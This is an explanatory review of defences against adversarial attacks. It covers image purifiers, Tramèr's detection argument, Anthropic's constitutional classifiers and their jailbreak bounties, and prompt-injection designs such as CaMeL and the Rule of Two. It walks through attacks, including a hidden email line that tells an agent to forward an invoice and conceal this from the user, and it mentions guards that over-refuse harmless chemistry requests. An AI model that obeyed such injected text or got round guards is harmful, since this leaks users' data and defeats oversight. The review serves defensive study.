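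Liu and Wei attribute the rest of the apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which a defence misleads gradient-based attacks while the model stays vulnerable. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had also concluded that purifiers depend on randomness to evade attacks. Relying on randomness is fair when an attacker gets only one try, because a server can draw new noise for every image and the attacker won't know it. But spam filters and many similar systems let people try again. A majority vote removes much of the benefit of retrying, but it still leaves robust accuracy far below the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with adversarial training.

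Purifiers' advantage against unfamiliar attacks is also in doubt. Li and colleagues trained a purifier on attacked images and found it much more robust than adversarial training against attacks not used to train either defense. But Kassis and colleagues tested two standard purifiers with attacks that limited how different an image could look, rather than how much any single pixel value could change. Robust accuracy was at most 3.1%, even with a majority vote, and adding an adversarially trained classifier didn't help.

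Purifiers have become faster. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use, but Li and colleagues found that a version with one denoising step instead of 100 had 91.8% clean accuracy and 41.4% robust accuracy, compared with 90.5% and 45.8% for the original.

Researchers still report high scores for purifiers. *TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10, well above the best adversarially trained network, but the attack used 20 steps and approximate gradients. Another purifier, MimicDiffusion, had a reported accuracy of 92.7%, but this fell to 25.8% under a majority vote when Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients. TARO therefore needs testing against a stronger attack, such as the one in *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which uses exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 noise samples.

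### Why detecting attacks is almost as hard as resisting them

A system could also reject images that look attacked. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector could be turned into a good classifier, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the original picture showed.

Suppose a detector is robust on an image x up to a distance ε. This means that it classifies x correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. An attacker now changes x by at most ε/2, producing x′. The following procedure classifies x′ correctly:

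1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x′, search the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the class that the detector gives to that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, which is within ε/2 of x. That image is therefore within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong class. For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

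A claim of 90% robust detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The claim for one detector was 75% robust accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2.9, which implies 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks, not on attacks designed to beat them. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors completely.

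The search in step 2 is infeasible for a neural network, so nobody could run the classifier that the proof constructs. A practical detector might therefore be possible even if an equally robust practical classifier isn't. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using unlimited computation on each image, and that the main obstacle seems to be a lack of training data, which his procedure doesn't add to. His argument makes very strong detection results suspicious but doesn't refute them.

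Detection has a modest advantage because it covers twice the perturbation budget. Certified results fit this closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector, which can also reject attacked images, reached 37% at 8/255.

### Guard classifiers for language models

Tramèr's argument depends on a measure of distance between inputs. Jailbreaks have no agreed measure, so the argument can't show whether a guard classifier for text will work. A guard also has a narrower task than an attack detector. It has to recognise whether a conversation contains the forbidden material an attack is meant to obtain, but not every trick used to obtain it.

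Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such guards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained it mostly on synthetic text:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
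2. Have a language model without safety training generate requests and replies for every topic on the list.
3. Translate and rephrase them, and add known jailbreak styles.
4. Have a language model write further attacks.
5. Train smaller or similar-sized language models to separate the forbidden material from the permitted, with a large collection of harmless text as extra examples.

One classifier screens the prompt. Another scores the reply after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read a reply while the model is still writing it. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and generate new training data.

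Sharma and colleagues then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. They focused on these because a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon. About 183 active participants, who knew how the system was designed, attacked the prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten, though nine succeeded on more than six.

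But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a real product. The researchers then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons, and tested it only with automated attacks. It cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later disclosed that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

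A separate comparison suggests that the guards blocked far more attacks than refusal training did. Attacks sampled from the participants' prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The first two figures are low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions, so the comparison may understate how well refusal training works against more direct attacks.

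### Making the guard cheaper

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. Its main classifier judges a reply together with the prompt, because some harmful replies look innocent by themselves. Running such a classifier on every conversation would need about 50% more computation than the older guards, so the system works in stages:

1. While the model writes, a linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations and turns it into a score for harm.
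2. If the score is low, the reply continues.
3. If it is high, a separate language model also scores the conversation.
4. The system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the other model, and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate guard takes about 8 billion. The probe and the separate guard also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two separate guards. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so developers can't move it to another model as they can a separate guard.

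| | 2025 prototype | 2025 practical version | 2026 production version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | About 4,720 hours by people | Automated attacks only | About 1,736 hours by people |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Under 5% of attacks succeeded | No universal jailbreak, one serious weakness |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without the guard | 0.05% |
| Added computation | Not given | 23.7% | 3.5% of what the older guards add |
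| Reported by | Sharma and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |

The new system adds less than 1% to the computation if the older guards still add about 24%. The new architecture can't explain most of the fall in refusals from 0.38%, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but thin. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in enough detail. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the production system, against 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate, they would have expected between three and four in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. Two intermediate versions also had lower rates than the older design, which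 makes luck a less likely explanation. But outside experts found universal jailbreaks for one of these versions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Why most alarms are false

A guard can have a low error rate and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, because hostile requests are rare. Suppose a service gets 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 hostile ones a day, and its filter catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

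- Real alarms: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- False alarms: 0.005 × 10,000,000 = 50,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 950 / 50,950 = 1.9%

Catching every hostile request would hardly change this share, since it would add only 50 real alarms. The developer has to reduce false alarms instead. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. Human review wouldn't solve the problem either, because checking all 50,950 alarms at one minute each would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days.

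This is why it helps to screen in stages. In Anthropic's test on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged only 0.05% of all exchanges. On the imaginary service, the probe would pass on about 550,000 exchanges, and the system would block about 5,000. A false alarm from the probe then leads to extra computation rather than a refusal. But if 950 of the 5,000 blocked requests were hostile, about four in five refusals would still affect harmless users.

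Those refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their guard increased refusals more for harmless chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifier did. If all 5,000 blocked requests came from the 100,000 daily requests about chemistry, one in twenty chemistry requests would be blocked. That would be a serious nuisance for chemists and their students, even though the average rate would be only 0.05%.

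### Can the filter itself be fooled?

Critics point out that a filter is usually another neural network, with the same kind of weakness as the model it protects. Attacks on DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, support them. Kassis and colleagues argue that a gradient attack through the whole system steers the diffusion model, so that the purifier itself produces the misleading image. Text filters have failed too, including four prompt-injection detectors among the twelve defences broken in the October 2025 study. In the critics' view, a filter adds one more network to attack and may give its owner false confidence.

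Supporters reply that an attacker's prompt now has to get past the guard and still get a correct and useful answer from the model. These aims can conflict. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two jailbreaks of a kind that could evade the older guards. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. But the difference between the two suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find a jailbreak that lowers the score less.

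Finding jailbreaks also takes time. In the later tests, people found four universal jailbreaks against the older guards and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one that worked against the new type of classifier took 100 hours, and was found before Anthropic made that classifier cheaper to run. The time required could deter a casual user but not a well-funded group, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work.

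However, a company that runs the model on its own servers has advantages that these tests don't measure. It can ban accounts that set off many alarms and retrain the guard on the attacks it finds. It can also keep details of its defences secret. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that transfer attacks on image classifiers work better when the attacker's substitute model and the target are either both defended or both undefended. Hiding whether a model is defended can therefore make it harder to attack. But secrecy can fail, so there is good reason to test a guard against people who know how it works, as Sharma and colleagues did.

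The criticism is strongest for purification, because an attacker with full knowledge of the system can break it on most images, and adversarial training resists the same attacks better. It is weaker for guards on a company's servers, where attackers can't compute gradients and every failed attempt may leave evidence. Such guards also made up for the weak refusals of the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that SecureBio tested.

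A guard gives no such protection to a model that anyone can download, because a user can run the model without the guard. Guards like Anthropic's also wouldn't stop most prompt injections, because they screen for a few kinds of dangerous knowledge, which an injected instruction needn't contain.

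## The case for limiting what a deceived model can do

Some prompt injections still succeed against the best-defended models, so many security engineers think developers should expect the model to be fooled sometimes and design the rest of the system to limit the harm. NIST's 2025 taxonomy offers designers the option of assuming that a model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious actors can reach it. They might then use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted sources only through narrow interfaces.

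David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The centre published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can strictly separate commands from data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* proposed training language models to make a similar separation, but David C argues that such training tries to add the concepts of "instructions" and "data" to a technology that only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish between them.

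David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. In the worst case, a prompt injection does as much damage as the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He therefore wants ordinary software, rather than another language model, to limit the system's actions. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the job may not suit a language model.

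### Permissions, confirmations and separate models

Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, gives each program only the access that its job requires. An assistant that summarises emails needs to read them, but not to send or delete them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't settle which actions an agent is authorised to take, so a login is too crude a limit. David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. While an assistant reads a stranger's email, for example, it can do only what the user would let the stranger do.

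Permissions that are each harmless can still be harmful in combination. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is only allowed to find and move files. An injection could get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with combinations directly. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

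- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An email assistant with all three can read a malicious email, collect private messages and send them away. Removing any one property prevents this attack. The assistant could read only emails from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or send messages only to trusted recipients. If a job needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person who approves each action. The rule is easy to apply, but it covers only the most serious outcomes. Meta lists spam and false statements in the agent's replies among the problems the rule doesn't address.

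Human confirmation has its own weaknesses. Checking a draft email on a computer is easy, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it is much harder through a voice assistant, and that an injection could hide stolen data in invisible characters. People who get too many requests also start to approve them without reading them. Confirmation is most useful when the system asks rarely, so the system needs another way to recognise safe actions.

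Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe several designs that come close to this, each of which gives up some flexibility:

| Design | Example | What an injection in the data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | A shop's chatbot sends a link to the customer's last order | Nothing, since the model doesn't read the data |
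| The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any data | Read today's calendar, then email it to a named manager | Change the text of the email |
| A separate model reads each document and may answer only yes or no | Find this month's invoices among many files | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text and stores its answers in variables that the planner can't read | Find an address in an email and write to it | Change the address |

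The programmer Simon Willison proposed the last design, Dual LLM, in 2023. It protects the choice of actions but not the details of each action.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds protection for those details. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls it the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI. A detector that catches 99% of attacks isn't good enough for him, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. CaMeL works like this:

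1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes all the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and has to return its answer in a set format, such as an email address.
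4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter refuses it or asks the user.

Labels become stricter as values are combined. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rules. A text is untrusted if any part of it is. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

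### An email that asks for an invoice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread emails. One of them comes from an attacker and contains a hidden line, which tells the assistant to forward the latest invoice from a supplier called Hartley to an outside address and to leave this email out of the summary. If the attack works on an unprotected agent, it goes like this:

1. The model calls the tool that reads emails, and the software adds all of them to the model's input.
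2. The model takes the hidden line for an instruction and searches the user's files for the invoice.
3. It calls the tool that sends email. The software carries out the call, because the user has permission to send emails.
4. It writes a normal summary of the other emails, so the user notices nothing.

With CaMeL, the planning model writes a program before the system opens any email:

```
emails  = read_unread_emails()
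summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
show_user(summary)
```

The program contains no calls that search files or send email. The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which may well follow it but has no tools. The attacker can distort the summary but can't get the invoice sent.

The attacker has a better chance when the task itself involves sending something. Suppose the user says, "Send the Hartley invoice to Priya. Her address is in today's email about the audit." The plan is now:

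```
email   = find_email("audit")
address = quarantined_model("Find Priya's address", email)
invoice = find_file("Hartley invoice")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

If the attacker wrote the email about the audit, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design would then send the invoice to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address carries the label of the email it came from, and the invoice carries a list of people who may read it. Under the policy for sending email, the interpreter stops and prompts the user because the recipient isn't on the list.

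The interpreter can't distinguish a false address from a new one that really is Priya's. It would show the user the same question in either case, so security here depends on whether the user checks the address closely.

### Security and completed tasks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat settings. Testers plant injections in the data the agent reads during these tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

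Other teams have confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, and compared CaMeL with an agent of their own called RANDORI:

| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
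|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text was enough to stop almost all of these attacks. Turning the policies on stopped the remaining few, but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never include, like the file search in the example above. The policies matter for the other 47. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed in advance, so the results probably understate how much the policies help against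 an attacker who deliberately targets a recipient's address.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in which a language model rewrote the injections after seeing which ones had worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten defences they compared, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

### Recovering the lost tasks

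Ma and colleagues found two systems that reduced the share of completed tasks less, each by at most 7 percentage points. Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and updates these rules as the agent works. ROPE allows a sensitive argument, such as a payee, only if its value can be traced to the user.

Progent, ROPE and a similar system called DRIFT did especially well when the user's request was vague. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, and in at most 63.9% where the user named the action. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack, let through 54.2% of the rewritten ones on the vaguest tasks. When the user has asked the agent to follow a document's instructions, an injection doesn't have to look like an order, so a filter has little to detect.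 With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the success rate was at most 11% for every kind of task.

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, can complete some tasks that full isolation would prevent, because it lets the planning model see small pieces of untrusted information. For example, a user might ask an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. A planner that receives no information from the emails can't choose the next step. In FIDES, a quarantined model outputs yes or no, and the planner may read this output because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the names into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

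With its policies on, FIDES stopped every real attack in AgentDojo, while 152 succeeded against an unprotected agent. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the setting, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. Some of that gap came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables, and it narrowed with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, with which FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

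RANDORI gets its higher scores partly by trusting more data. Its planning model can mark some untrusted data as acceptable for a sensitive action, but only while writing the plan, before seeing any of the data. With MiMo-v2.5, RANDORI completed 31 of 48 tasks with this option and 26 without it. The option also made both successful attacks possible. In each, the user asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

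Another approach is to check an agent's program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its actions in the programming language Scala. Secret data arrives in a sealed container, and the compiler accepts only operations on the data that can't write a file, use the network or have any other outside effect. An agent can compare two secret contracts, but the compiler rejects any program that would send their contents elsewhere. Odersky and colleagues report no significant drop in the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues report that only one of 1,926 attacks on the system succeeded in AgentDojo.

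*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to CaMeL, whose policies otherwise apply to one tool call at a time. It translates the whole plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of that path and rewrites the plan. This keeps the system from working through a long task only to have the last step refused. The diagram includes some paths the plan can't actually take, so the check may also reject some safe plans.

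### Policies, plans and wrong answers

Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues name as a limitation of CaMeL. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such rules himself. A company can pay specialists to decide who may receive its invoices, but someone with a personal assistant will probably accept the default settings. If those are too loose, the labels protect very little, and if they are too strict, the user will get used to clicking "approve".

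The software that tracks the labels can also have gaps, and Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change takes place. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and anyone who sees "rich" learns that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues wrote RANDORI in a small language of their own and used a proof checker to verify that labelled information can't leak this way. The proof holds only if the developer has labelled the sources correctly, and it doesn't cover data that the planner has chosen to trust.

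Planning ahead becomes harder when an agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. The agents' plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, because a plan has to cover whatever might appear on the screen. Multi-agent systems also become less useful with CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), most of the loss came from applying CaMeL to each agent separately, and extending the protection across all the agents generally increased it slightly.

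Some requests inherently give the attacker control. If a user says "pay the bill in this file" and an attacker has written the file, the agent does what the user asked when it pays the attacker. No label can distinguish this from an honest bill. The system can refuse all such requests, which makes it less useful, or accept some of them and the risk they carry. Garby and colleagues note that nearly all the attacks that still count as successes against CaMeL, FIDES, RANDORI and the Scala system are either of this kind or cases where the agent merely quoted an attacker's text.

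These designs also don't help when the answer itself does the harm. An email can instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the user may then miss something important. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. A recruitment system with no tools would still give the recruiter the wrong recommendation. The designs don't stop most jailbreaks either, because the attacker is the user and wants only the text of the reply.

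### Cameras and other sensors

Engineers can also limit what happens after an image classifier gives a wrong answer, even though it has no tools to take away. They can have a car check the camera's result against other evidence before acting on it. A laser scanner or a radar measures distance directly, so a sticker that makes a camera miss a parked lorry doesn't remove the lorry's echo. A map may show that a motorway has no stop signs. Software can also check whether a result is physically plausible, since a real pedestrian doesn't appear for only one video frame or stand five metres tall.

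A second sensor adds less protection if one attack can fool both. If an attack hides an object from the camera in 60% of attempts and from the laser scanner in 5%, and the failures are independent, both sensors miss it in only 3%. But an attacker will look for something that affects both. In 2021 Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shapes hid them from a driving system's camera and laser scanner at the same time, and the attack still worked when they 3D-printed the objects. A second camera running the same network adds even less protection, because an image that fools one will often fool the other.

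Engineers also have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, an attacker has to fool both to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car brake for nothing. Requiring both sensors to agree before the car brakes reverses this, so fooling one is enough to hide an obstacle. A sudden stop on a motorway is dangerous too, so a car might respond to a disagreement by slowing down gradually.

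Many vision systems have no second source of information to check their answers against. A laser scanner can confirm that a road sign is there, but it can't read the speed limit printed on it. A content filter has only the picture, and a wrong answer from it is harmful in itself.

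## What evidence shows that a defence works

The usual evidence for a defence is that an attack on it failed. But an attack can also fail because the evaluators chose the wrong one, set it up badly or stopped it too early, and readers can't tell the difference from the robust accuracy alone. Four times since 2017, researchers have collected published defences and attacked them again more carefully. Each time, most or all of the defences were much weaker than their developers had reported.

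### The record

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and evaded all ten. On images of handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attack designed to evade it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger.

Nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The attacks did not break the other two, which both used adversarial training, but the developers of one had claimed only 16% accuracy under attack, with perturbations limited to half the usual size.

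Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). Accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16% for one defence and from 55% to 37% for another. The developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

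*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports attacks on twelve defences of language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The 2020 and 2025 teams picked defences to cover a range of ideas, so their results can't show what share of all defences would fail. The earlier samples are fairer because Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every eligible defence at one conference. Of the 19 defences in those two samples, 17 failed at least in part.

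### Gradient masking

PGD can find a damaging change to the input only if the gradient points towards one. A defence that makes the gradient unreliable can therefore stop PGD without making the network harder to fool.

For example, suppose a network has two classes and scores the correct one 2 higher than the wrong one, which gives the wrong class a probability of 12%. Multiplying the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer for any image, so the same adversarial examples fool it. But the gap between the two scores grows to 200, and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD stays where it started. An attacker can recover the useful gradient by dividing the scores by 100.

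Athalye and colleagues found three kinds of gradient masking in the ICLR defences and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the colour values. The attacker runs the real step when classifying the image, but uses a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient.
- Some add randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as in the attacks on DiffPure.
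- Some run a long loop of calculations before they classify, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back through the loop. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through it.

They also listed five signs of masking. None of them should appear if the gradient attack is working properly:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
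- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no perturbation budget still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

One defence published at ICLR converted each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack, but only 67% under attacks computed on a different network. This gap was a sign that the white-box attack was too weak, since an attacker who knows everything about a network can do whatever a less informed attacker can. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the conversion with a smooth approximation in the gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

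Researchers later began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against this, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network, because the signs don't reveal every case of gradient masking.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Developers who test their own defence also choose the settings of the attack, and a poor choice makes the defence look better. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), takes that choice away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

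1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the usual loss.
2. The same attack with a different loss, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. This gets around the masking trick in the example above. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class, again with nine targets.
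4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same for both. Either attack alone would suggest a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they show that it is at most 50%.

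RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences. *RobustBench* (2020) bars defences that use randomness or optimisation during classification, and requires that a network generally have non-zero gradients. These three conditions closely match the three kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues found. The organisers accept that these rules may bias the ranking, but they would rather have reliable results than admit every defence. They plan to relax the rules once reliable tests exist for the excluded kinds of defence. Purifiers such as DiffPure don't qualify, so their absence from the leaderboard isn't evidence against them.

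*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks many attacks by running them on the same models under the same limits. It scores each attack by how close it comes, over a range of budgets, to the best result any of them achieved. This exposes weak attacks, but even the best known attack may miss many adversarial examples.

### Attacks designed for one defence

A defence can stop any fixed attack without being secure. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on. Changing the shift to 14 stops an attack that shifts letters back 13 places, but the cipher is just as easy to break.

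One of the thirteen defences from 2020, a detector, shows how an adaptive attack is designed. It relied on two weaknesses of known attacks. Some leave the image so close to the boundary between classes that a little random noise changes the answer, while others push it so far across that the network becomes unusually confident. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered the image under attack until the network gave it nearly the same scores as a normal photograph from another class. The detector then found little that was unusual, and one version caught only 17% of the attacks. When the team also averaged over the detector's random noise, it caught none.

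Most of the thirteen developers had tried their own adaptive attacks but made mistakes. Some reused an attack that had beaten a different defence. Others combined so many objectives in one loss that PGD couldn't optimise them all. One system had a separate detector for each class, and an image had to get past only the detector for the class the network had chosen. The developers designed their attack to raise the other detectors' scores too, although those made no difference. Targeting only the relevant detector cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

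AutoAttack would have revealed only some of these failures. Its developers had tested it on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors.

### The October 2025 study

No automatic attack on text is as reliable as PGD is on images, so Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. In all four, the attacker proposes some text, sees how well it works, and tries to improve the most promising attempts.

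- **Gradients:** GCG, the token-swapping search, chose the text. The team considers such attacks unreliable and used this one against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** A language model wrote attacks, saw the results, and was trained to do better. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- **Search:** A language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. This attack could query the target up to 800 times.
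- **People:** More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They beat all 40 of its challenges.

The twelve defences were special prompts, trained models, separate detectors and tests that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore planted instructions. The search raised this to 96%.

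The table shows prompt injection results on 80 AgentDojo cases, with two underlying models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
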